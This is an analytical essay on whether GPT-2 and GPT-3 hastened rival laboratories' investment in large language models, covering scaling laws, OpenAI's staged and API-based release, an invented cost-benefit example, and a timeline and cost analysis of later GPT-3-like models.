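# How far GPT-2 and GPT-3 accelerated rival investment in large language models

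## What were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what was new in them?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, published GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but otherwise had nearly the same design. Over the next few years, other laboratories built models of the same kind. Analysts disagree about how many of them would have done so without GPT-2 and GPT-3, and how soon.

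### How a language model learns

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). The loss, which penalizes bad predictions, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Training lowers the loss by slightly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, after each batch of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so a laboratory can use as much as it can collect and clean.

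Both models are Transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. Older recurrent networks worked through a passage one step at a time. A Transformer uses attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*, this allows far more of the computation to run in parallel. This parallelism made very large models practical.

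Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, data and training compute while leaving the design largely unchanged. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a Transformer, this is roughly six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more.

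### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It called the model a direct scale-up of GPT, its model from the year before, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI used only pages that users of the forum Reddit had shared in links that earned at least three points from other users.

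GPT-2 could write coherent text for a page or more, although OpenAI admitted that a good sample usually took a few tries. It could also do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave it a document followed by questions, and its answers scored 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. That score matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. But it was far below the best specialised systems, as were most of GPT-2's results on question answering, summarisation and translation. OpenAI still expected performance to rise with more compute and data, and noted in its announcement that others had published similar hypotheses.

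OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May 2019, gave selected partners access to the larger ones, and released the full model in November. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at the start and to gain time for discussion. The staged release held back the trained model, the dataset and the training code, but OpenAI made the method public from the first day.

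### What the scaling laws already implied

Eleven months later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the expectation that bigger would be better. Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI. They trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss each time. The results fell on smooth curves called scaling laws: measured regularities that predict how a model's error falls as size, data and compute grow. For a model with N parameters and ample data the fitted curve was

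Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Because the exponent is small, loss falls steadily but slowly as models grow, by about 5 percent with each doubling of the parameters. The details of the design hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's own shape, which had 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues advised laboratories with more compute to use most of it on making the model larger. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger and would process about twice as much text.

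The formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published by Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020, gives a model with 175 billion parameters a loss about 30 percent lower than that of a model the size of GPT-2. This means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from roughly 10 percent to 20 percent. Readers could therefore estimate, four months before GPT-3 appeared, roughly how much better a much larger model of the same design would predict text. The general idea was neither new nor private to OpenAI. The paper cited earlier studies of scaling, including one from 2017 by a team at the Chinese company Baidu.

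One open question, however, was whether the curves would hold so far beyond the data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), so the trend had to break at or before that point. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, would fall below the central estimate but above the bottom of the range, so there was a real possibility that the trend would break before reaching its scale.

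It was also unclear what abilities a lower loss would bring. The formula did not predict, for example, the size at which a model would learn to add. Kaplan and colleagues noted that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, and they left it to later work to check whether better prediction carried over to useful tasks.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran the test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The ten researchers who wrote the scaling laws paper were all among its 31 authors, and its list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. The team trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and named the largest GPT-3.

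| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers × width | 48 × 1,600 | 96 × 12,288 |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus books, Wikipedia and other curated sources |
| Access | Staged release, complete by November 2019 | Paid interface |

Brown and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly ten times their figure for T5, the 11-billion-parameter model that Google had built in 2019. The GPT-3 figure assumes six operations per parameter for each token, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. One estimate from 2020 put the cost of the computing at about $5 million, excluding salaries. Brown and colleagues said that cost kept them from retraining the model after a bug left some benchmark questions in the training text. They instead measured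 the effect, found it small on most tests, and dropped or flagged the results they did not trust.

OpenAI kept the trained GPT-3 model on its own machines and sold access to it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, but the paper had been public since May, so May is the fairer starting point for measuring how quickly rivals reacted.

The paper's title refers to few-shot learning, which means doing a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and adjusting the model's parameters on them. With few-shot learning, a user types perhaps 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains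 only an instruction.

Performance on two-digit addition depended strongly on model size. Each prompt contained 50 solved sums, followed by a new one for the model to solve.

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |

Models the size of GPT-2 almost entirely lack the skill, and results up to 6.7 billion parameters gave little reason to expect the improvement in larger models. This example makes GPT-3 look somewhat better than it was. It answered only 29 percent of two-digit multiplication problems correctly, and on most of the standard benchmarks performance improved much more smoothly with size.

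GPT-3's results against specialised systems were mixed. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2 percent when given a few examples, compared with 60.5 for the best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory. On SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tasks, it scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system, and it did no better than chance on one component, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A buyer who wanted one task done well still had reason to fine-tune a smaller model. GPT-3 stood out because a single model could do dozens of tasks passably with hardly any preparation.

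The scaling laws held over another hundredfold increase in compute, with the loss deviating only slightly from the predicted curve. This outcome was less obvious in the spring of 2020 than it seems now. That April, Bisk and colleagues argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong way forward. Part of their evidence came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where doubling the size of the largest models had brought a gain of just 1.5 percent. GPT-3 raised the best score on that test from 68.0 to 76.2 percent with no examples, and to 86.4 percent with a few.

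### What OpenAI inherited and what it added

Most of GPT-3's design came from GPT-2. Brown and colleagues wrote that they used the same model and architecture, except that in alternate layers each token attends only to a limited neighbourhood, a way to save computation that OpenAI researchers had published in 2019. The training objective was also the same. A formula from the scaling laws paper, which puts a Transformer's parameter count at about 12 × layers × width², gives the size of both models almost exactly, using 48 layers and a width of 1,600 for GPT-2 and 96 layers and a width of 12,288 for GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, calls GPT-2 "functionally similar" to GPT-3 and says participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its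 data.

Even few-shot learning had a precedent in GPT-2. In the conference version of their paper, Brown and colleagues pointed out that some of GPT-2's supposedly zero-shot results had relied on examples in the prompt, and they called the earlier work a promising proof of concept. They added a systematic study and found that the method became competitive at a size no one had tried. The largest dense language model before GPT-3 (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had 17 billion parameters.

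The engineering of the training run was also new. The model was too big for the memory of one chip, so the team split it across many, both by dividing individual layers and by placing different layers on different chips, on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. Team members also wrote faster low-level code for the processors and found ways to save memory. A participant at the workshop compared such projects to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. The paper contains little of this know-how and covers the splitting of the model in a few sentences. It does give layer counts, learning rates, batch sizes and the mixture of training data, which would have saved an imitator some trial and error.

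GPT-3 could therefore influence rivals in two ways, through technical novelty and through a demonstration effect. Technical novelty is new method or knowledge that lets others build what they could not build before. The demonstration effect is the change in others' plans that comes from seeing that something works or is profitable, apart from any method they learn from it. GPT-3 offered little technical novelty to a company such as Google, which had invented the Transformer and already trained models of 11 billion parameters. If GPT-3 changed such a company's course, it probably did so by showing whether a far larger model was worth the money. The question is how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 changed the plans and budgets of Google, its sister laboratory DeepMind, Asian laboratories and investors, and how many months earlier rival models arrived than they would have if OpenAI had never built the two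 models or had kept them to itself.

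## How can a result change rivals' plans without giving them a new method?

When researchers see that a competitor's model works, they raise their estimate of what a larger model of their own would do. One of them, who may have wanted such a model for years, can now show managers a finished example. The managers then assign computing time and engineers to a project. This process can fail at any step. People may overlook the result or explain it away, the project's advocate may have no influence, or the laboratory may have no chips to spare.

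The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described such a change of mind in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern knew the papers on scaling laws, but thought the results of other recent large models suggested that the curves had begun to bend. By 100 billion parameters, it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 passed that size and stayed on the curve, and Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. No new technique prompted this change, since the same essay calls GPT-3's design obsolete. Gwern was an essayist with no laboratory budget to commit, but if the scaling laws had left a close and sympathetic reader unsure, they probably left some research managers unsure too.

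The scaling laws gave advocates inside a company an argument for funding large models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the laws "de-risk" investment, because a company can spend a known sum for a roughly predictable return, whereas much speculative research has open-ended costs and uncertain returns. They thought this might help justify the spending inside large institutions, but they describe no actual budget decision. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, so they wrote from experience but also had a stake in the importance of that work.

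A finished model could persuade managers who were not convinced by the scaling curves, because the curves did not show which abilities a lower loss would bring. For example, they did not predict GPT-3's sudden success at addition.

Rivals persuaded by a result still need the hardware to act on it, however. Connor Leahy recalled on The Jim Rutt Show podcast (*Transcript of Currents 033*) that he and some friends were talking about GPT-3 and joked that it would be fun to build their own. One of them took the joke seriously, and the group became EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that set out to train an open copy. GPT-3 had prompted the project, but Shevlane reports in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, that by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a model of that size because Google's free computing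 scheme could not supply enough hardware. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company, then offered to buy the chips, but a global shortage delayed them. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

GPT-3 was more affordable for large companies. It used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. A company that could pay for AlphaGo Zero could also pay for GPT-3 if its managers thought the result would be worth having.

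### A funding decision with invented numbers

The following example is invented. A training run costs $15 million. It pays $60 million if scaling works and nothing if it does not. If a laboratory puts the chance that scaling works at p, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

60p − 15

The run is therefore worth funding when p is above 15/60, or 25 percent. A laboratory that puts p at 10 percent expects to get back $6 million, so it declines. Then a competitor demonstrates a large model that works, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 50 percent. It now expects to get back $30 million and goes ahead, although it has learned no new technique and the run costs the same.

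Suppose the competitor had instead published a method that cut the cost to $12 million. The bar would fall to 12/60, or 20 percent, and the laboratory that put the chance of success at 10 percent would still decline. Cutting the cost by a fifth is a respectable technical advance, but it does little to persuade a laboratory that expects the project to fail.

A laboratory that raises its estimate of the probability that scaling works from 10 percent to 50 percent moves from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds. That is the right response to a result that was nine times as likely if scaling works as if it does not. Other laboratories that read the evidence the same way would also multiply their own odds by nine.

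| Belief before | Belief after the demonstration | Decision with no news | Decision with the cheaper method only | Decision with the demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 10% | 50% | Decline | Decline | Proceed |
| 22% | 72% | Decline | Proceed | Proceed |
| 40% | 86% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

The demonstration changes the decisions of laboratories that started below the threshold but close enough for the evidence to move them past it, here between about 4 and 25 percent. The cheaper method changes the decisions only of those between 20 and 25 percent. A laboratory that was already convinced would have built the model anyway, and a firm sceptic stays out despite seeing the same evidence. The total effect on an industry therefore depends on what its laboratories believed beforehand, which outsiders rarely know.

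Gwern thought in 2020 that most rivals firmly doubted the scaling hypothesis. Because the hypothesis was so unpopular, and so hard to prove except by scaling up models, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. That forecast now looks wrong. Ganguli and colleagues report that about a year after GPT-3, companies in several countries announced a burst of models of similar size, although some of these companies may have been convinced before GPT-3.

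A demonstration can change the size of the prize as well as a laboratory's belief that scaling will work. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a large model advertises the institution that built it, which can help with recruiting, sell unrelated services or serve national pride. If GPT-3 raised the prize in the example to $150 million, a laboratory that gave scaling a 10 percent chance of success would break even without changing its estimate. But if the first company wins most of the customers and leaves a prize of only $25 million, the threshold rises to 60 percent, and a laboratory whose estimate has risen to 50 percent after the demonstration still stays out.

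A laboratory that declined today might still go ahead later. Suppose the cost of the run halves every two years. The laboratory at 10 percent would go ahead once the cost fell to $6 million, about 32 months later, even if it learned nothing new. The demonstration would then have brought its project forward by at most 32 months, and by less if other evidence would have persuaded it sooner. A demonstration can therefore have a large effect on today's decision but speed up the project only modestly.

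### When people noticed GPT-3

OpenAI did little to promote the GPT-3 paper. A staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed it by months, partly out of concern about the race towards more advanced AI, and had then put out "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs. OpenAI published no blog post to introduce it, and the paper did not prominently display samples of the model's writing. According to Gwern, researchers showed remarkably little interest.

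The search data fit that account. Shevlane charted worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" during 2020. Searches stayed at about 1 to 2 percent of their peak from the paper's publication on 28 May until 11 July, then rose steeply and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July. OpenAI had opened its paid interface to a first group of users in June, and in mid-July those users began posting what they had made with it.

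Shevlane also collected about 63,000 tweets posted between 12 and 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. The number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, or roughly 3,000 including retweets. The most shared and liked tweets came from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working code. Shevlane warns against relying too heavily on the counts, because Twitter did not say whether it had supplied every relevant tweet. The timing is more reliable, since the Google figures show the same surge.

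Both measures track public attention, and the people who approve large training runs are a tiny part of the public. A few hundred specialists could have read the paper closely in June without visibly changing worldwide search figures. The quiet weeks therefore do not show that rival laboratories ignored GPT-3, but they do suggest that executives, founders and investors who do not read technical papers mostly heard about it in July, when they could watch it work.

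### Was the paper the risky disclosure?

OpenAI published the paper but kept the trained model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains the reasoning by distinguishing software as information, which people can inspect, copy and alter, from software as a tool, which people can use. An interface lets customers use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. Through the interface, OpenAI could set rules, monitor use and cut off anyone who broke them, whereas it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

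This arrangement protects the model, which makes most sense if the model is the hardest part for others to reproduce. A second OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that this was true of GPT-3, because compute was the scarcest input and contributed the most. The algorithm and training method, the staff member said, were not very sensitive because they were so close to GPT-2's. The same person said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, depended more on "algorithmic secret sauce" than GPT-3 did.

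Shevlane records that some researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI thought the GPT-3 paper itself was risky to release, because its main message was so simple. It showed anyone with enough money that a known design, plus much more compute and data, would yield impressive abilities. In their view, laboratories that believed this would train their own models, whatever OpenAI did with its copy, and the world would have less time to prepare for more powerful systems. Leahy told Shevlane that before GPT-3 people had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and that this attitude had usefully slowed the field down. He thought OpenAI had destroyed that attitude, and that doing so was potentially among the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

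The two positions concern different people. Withholding the model hinders someone who wants to flood the internet with fake articles but doesn't have millions of dollars. It worked fairly well for that purpose. Other groups released open copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months of its first announcement, but in February 2022, about 21 months after the GPT-3 paper, Shevlane could find no open model that matched GPT-3. Withholding the model is much less of a hindrance to a company that owns a large cluster and needs only a reason to use it. The critics have the better argument about what accelerated well-funded rivals.

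Leahy's recollections may exaggerate how much the GPT-3 paper revealed. He was recalling the mood of the field, but some people were already taking scale seriously: by early 2020 Google had built T5 and OpenAI had published the scaling laws. Leahy was also leading an attempt to release an open version of GPT-3, arguing that researchers needed to study such models closely, so his view of which disclosures were harmful was not simple.

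The July surge further complicates the argument because the interface that made GPT-3 famous was supposed to be OpenAI's cautious way to share it. Shevlane calls the interface a double-edged sword for that reason. Customers learned nothing from it about how to train a large model, but they and everyone who saw their posts learned what one could do. OpenAI could withdraw a customer's access at any time, but people would still know what the model could do.

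### Telling a demonstration from a new method

The best evidence would be a record of what a rival lacked before GPT-3 appeared. If the rival already had the design, engineers and hardware but began a large project only after seeing the result, a demonstration effect is the likelier explanation. If it had been trying and failing to build such a model, and succeeded after adopting something from the paper, technical novelty explains the success. Internal budget requests would help a great deal, because they could show whether staff cited GPT-3's test scores to justify a project or used its learning rates or data mixture to plan one. Companies seldom publish such documents, so analysts rely on interviews, in which people reconstruct their motives years later and may have reasons to play down a rival's influence.

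New methods and demonstrations should also draw the strongest reactions from different laboratories. New methods should most help groups that are short of expertise, while a demonstration should most influence groups that have the expertise and the money but have been unsure whether to spend it.

The gap between the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and the posts that made the model famous in July provides another test. The posts contained no new information about how to train it, since the technical details had been public for seven weeks. If an executive first approved a large language model in August after watching GPT-3 write code, the demonstration prompted the decision. An approval in June is harder to interpret, because the paper supplied the results and the technical details together.

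EleutherAI took its goal from OpenAI but got much of the means from other companies. Like OpenAI, it had to split its model across many chips, and its main tools for doing so were DeepSpeed, a code library from Microsoft, and Megatron, from the chip company NVIDIA. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, sells access to a similar model. Shevlane noticed that many mentions of AI21 in its terms of use link to OpenAI's charter. Whoever drafted those terms had evidently studied how OpenAI ran its business, but we can't tell from this whether AI21 would have trained its model without GPT-3.

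Some knowledge is hard to classify as either demonstration or method. Scaling laws raise confidence that a large training run will be worthwhile, as a demonstration does, but engineers can also use them to decide how to divide a budget between model size and data. Even the news that a plain design works at large scale has some technical value, because a laboratory can then stop searching for a cleverer one.

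People who change employers make it even harder to separate a result's effect on plans from its effect on methods, because they bring both conviction and skill. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which uses language models of up to 52 billion parameters, has among its authors Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on the scaling laws paper. By then all four worked at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Such a team needed neither a public demonstration to believe in scaling nor a published method. Its work owes a great deal to GPT-3, but through experience that people could not get from reading the GPT-3 paper.

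Private knowledge of GPT-3 also makes its influence on rivals harder to date. The model existed for months before the paper appeared, and from about January 2020 OpenAI's staff could try the company's large models through an internal version of the interface. Any of them might have mentioned the results to friends at other laboratories, though Shevlane's interviews do not show that anyone did. The first staff member described those months as white-knuckled, because another laboratory might have published first. This suggests that people inside OpenAI thought a rival could be close, but not that they knew of one. Publication dates alone are not enough to tell whether managers at a laboratory that turned towards larger models in the spring of 2020 had heard about GPT-3 privately, read the scaling laws paper, or reached the same view on their own.

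## How soon did other laboratories build comparable models?

Other groups matched GPT-2's size within six months of its announcement. Matching GPT-3 took longer. DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper but did not announce it for another year. Models similar in size to GPT-3 began to appear from other companies in the spring of 2021, but outside researchers could not download a comparable one until May 2022.

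### After GPT-2

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. Like OpenAI, they gathered web pages from links on Reddit. They adapted the code of Grover, a model of the same size that other academics had built that spring to study machine-written fake news. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

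In the same month NVIDIA announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters, trained with its Megatron-LM software. Its engineers kept closely to GPT-2's design and added a fairly simple way to split each layer across several chips. Google published T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October. T5 is less closely based on GPT-2. One half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output, and during training it fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Microsoft followed in February 2020 with Turing-NLG, a next-token predictor with 17 billion parameters, which its engineers trained with the help of NVIDIA's code.

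The largest dense language model therefore grew about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. GPT-2 doesn't account for all of that growth, since only the Brown researchers were trying to reproduce it and Google had its own line of language models. But three large companies were already willing to train models of around 10 billion parameters before GPT-3, though none had tried 100 billion.

### The models that followed GPT-3

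The most detailed timeline of the models that followed GPT-3 is in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Cottier looked for "GPT-3-like" models, which he defined as dense models that predict text, used at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute (about a third of GPT-3's total), and had enough training data to roughly follow the scaling laws. He used a compute threshold because test scores are hard to compare across models, especially when one works in English and another in Korean.

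Cottier searched a public database of machine learning models, asked people in the field what he had missed, and found 13 models that met the definition by 1 September 2022. These were GPT-3 and 12 successors. The table lists them with two models that nearly met the definition, marked with an asterisk. Most of the training dates and comparisons with GPT-3 are Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Builder | Parameters | Finished training | Published | Compared with GPT-3 |
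|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α* | Huawei and partners | 207B | About October 2020 | April 2021 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280B | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver | 204B | About May 2021 | May 2021 | Uncertain |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178B | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530B | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
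| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245B | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably similar |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | 137B | By September 2021 | September 2021 | Probably worse |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260B | About September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | 540B | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B* | EleutherAI | 20B | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
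| OPT-175B | Meta | 175B | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, but disputed |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70B | By March 2022 | March 2022 | Better |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176B | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130B | By August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

Parameter counts are a poor way to compare these models. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on about 40 billion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion. Its training used 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and outperformed it with the same compute, because DeepMind trained it on far more text.

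The count of 13 also depends on some uncertain estimates. Cottier treats a typical compute estimate as uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and published figures for HyperClova differ by a factor of ten. GPT-NeoX-20B used an estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, missing the threshold by 7 percent. A slightly different threshold would change the number of successors but not the overall pattern of one private model in late 2020, followed by at least five more that finished training between May and September 2021.

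Most of these laboratories changed GPT-3's design, language or size to try to get a better result, rather than copy it. Cottier calls this incremental research. He knew of only two groups, EleutherAI and Meta, that had set out to reproduce GPT-3 at full scale. He asked EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy about others, and was pointed to a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a Japanese model about half that size, which was probably the work of one person. Both are far too small to count as replications.

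### Choosing the start and end dates

The seven months given for DeepMind are measured from the day OpenAI published GPT-3 to the month DeepMind finished training Gopher. Other pairs of dates give quite different intervals, because both companies waited before publishing their results.

Cottier defines a publication delay as the time between when a paper could have been ready, had the team written it up at once, and when it came out. Rethink Priorities estimates the delay at four months for GPT-3 and nine months for Gopher, and thinks both companies were partly trying to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Without the delays, the GPT-3 paper would have appeared around January 2020 and the Gopher paper around March 2021, 14 months apart instead of about 18.

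OpenAI's technical lead over DeepMind is fairly measured by comparing the dates when each company had a working model. OpenAI's staff were using the company's large models internally by about January 2020, so the lead was at least 11 months. Seven months is the better measure of how quickly DeepMind reacted, since most of its staff could not react to a paper they had not seen. DeepMind took at most that long to decide, because the seven months include the training.

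A capable team can build such a model quickly. Cottier estimates that OpenAI took 92 days from starting the project to finishing GPT-3, and that Meta took 78 days for OPT-175B. If DeepMind worked at a similar pace, it could have begun as late as September 2020 and still finished in December. A December finish is equally consistent with a project already under way in May.

The delays also affect who could have influenced whom. A founder or executive planning a large model in early 2021 could read about GPT-3 but not Gopher. AI21 Labs, Naver and Inspur all published their models before DeepMind revealed Gopher, so its success cannot have encouraged them unless someone told them privately. For most of the first year after May 2020, GPT-3 was the only public evidence that a dense model of this size worked.

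### The first open equals

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta trained it mainly to replicate GPT-3, with the same number of parameters, and let researchers download it if their application was approved. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could have obtained it that way. In July, BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. BigScience was an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face had started with French public research agencies, which contributed computing time worth an estimated $3.4 million.

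Cottier counts a model as a successful replication if it has the same architecture as the original and scores within 2 percent of it on the same tests. He chose 2 percent partly because Meta had described OPT-175B's performance as comparable to GPT-3's, so the threshold was not fully independent of the model he was judging. When a reader later challenged his counting OPT-175B as a successful replication, Cottier replied that he probably would not do so if he were starting again. On that stricter view, nobody had publicly replicated GPT-3 by the end of his survey, and 23 months is a minimum for how long replication took.

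DeepMind, Google and Microsoft had all trained better models by then, but they had little reason to spend millions of dollars on an exact copy of an older one. The 23 months therefore reflect how long it took for a capable company to want to give such a model away, more than how hard it was to build one.

Open versions of GPT-2 had arrived much faster. Cottier says this is because GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute to train and because OpenAI released no smaller versions this time. A couple of academics with a cloud computing grant could afford to copy GPT-2, while copying GPT-3 cost millions.

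### What held others back

According to Rethink Priorities, compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $33 million. The 2020 estimate of about $5 million is at the bottom of that range. He thinks OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing in total, including experiments and failed runs. In an average project of this kind, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's training data would have cost well under a million dollars.

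The price of training a comparable model fell quickly. Cottier puts the final training run for OPT-175B at $1.7 million, a seventh of his figure for GPT-3. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chip, which cost about the same to rent in 2022 as the V100 that OpenAI had used but has 2.5 times the top speed. Meta also reported running its chips at 47 percent of their top speed, compared with 21 percent for GPT-3. Together, the two improvements give a factor of about 5.6, which accounts for most of the saving. Cottier is wary of the reported percentages because laboratories may measure them differently.

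Skill mattered largely because it saved compute. Cottier describes the relationship with a simple formula:

Total computing cost = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the list price of one operation. D is the fraction of the list price the laboratory pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' top speed it achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by the computing in the final run, so a team that makes many false starts has a high K.

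Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $820,000 at the 2022 list price for A100 chips if the chips had always run at top speed. Starting from that figure, Cottier's illustrative values for two kinds of team give very different total costs.

| | K | D | U | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Small team renting chips | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

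Cottier estimates that a team of four people, with two years of full-time experience between them on models of a billion parameters or more, would pay nearly nine times as much as a more skilled team that owns its chips. Owning chips accounts for a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of four comes from making fewer mistakes and running the chips efficiently. The inputs are guesses, and Cottier is only 70 percent confident in the broad conclusion, but it explains why a lack of skill alone was not an absolute barrier, since a team with enough money could learn on the job.

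Two people at EleutherAI, Sid Black and Stella Biderman, did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, and the group spent essentially none of its own money because CoreWeave supplied the chips. The team reached 37.5 percent of the chips' top speed, better than Cottier assumes for a small team. About two-thirds of its compute went into the final run, which makes K, the ratio of total compute to final-run compute, only 1.5. Biderman told Cottier that they had already trained several smaller models, including one with 6 billion parameters, and that they had "probably got a bit lucky" with so little testing.

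Black told Cottier that compute had limited the team more than talent had. Cottier inferred from this, with 65 percent confidence, that EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough chips. Black knew the work better than anyone, but people tend to underestimate a job they have not yet done, and a run nearly nine times the size would have brought new failures. The group's results are still fairly good evidence that the necessary skill existed outside the big companies by early 2022.

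Better knowledge would have helped EleutherAI too. In March 2022, two months after it finished training, DeepMind published revised scaling laws that put more weight on data:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives a loss of about 2.00. Cottier found that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI had already used nearly that much compute to train a model of similar size. It could have matched GPT-3's loss with this recipe, but the recipe came just too late. EleutherAI would also have needed far more text than OpenAI had used, and an equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on every task.

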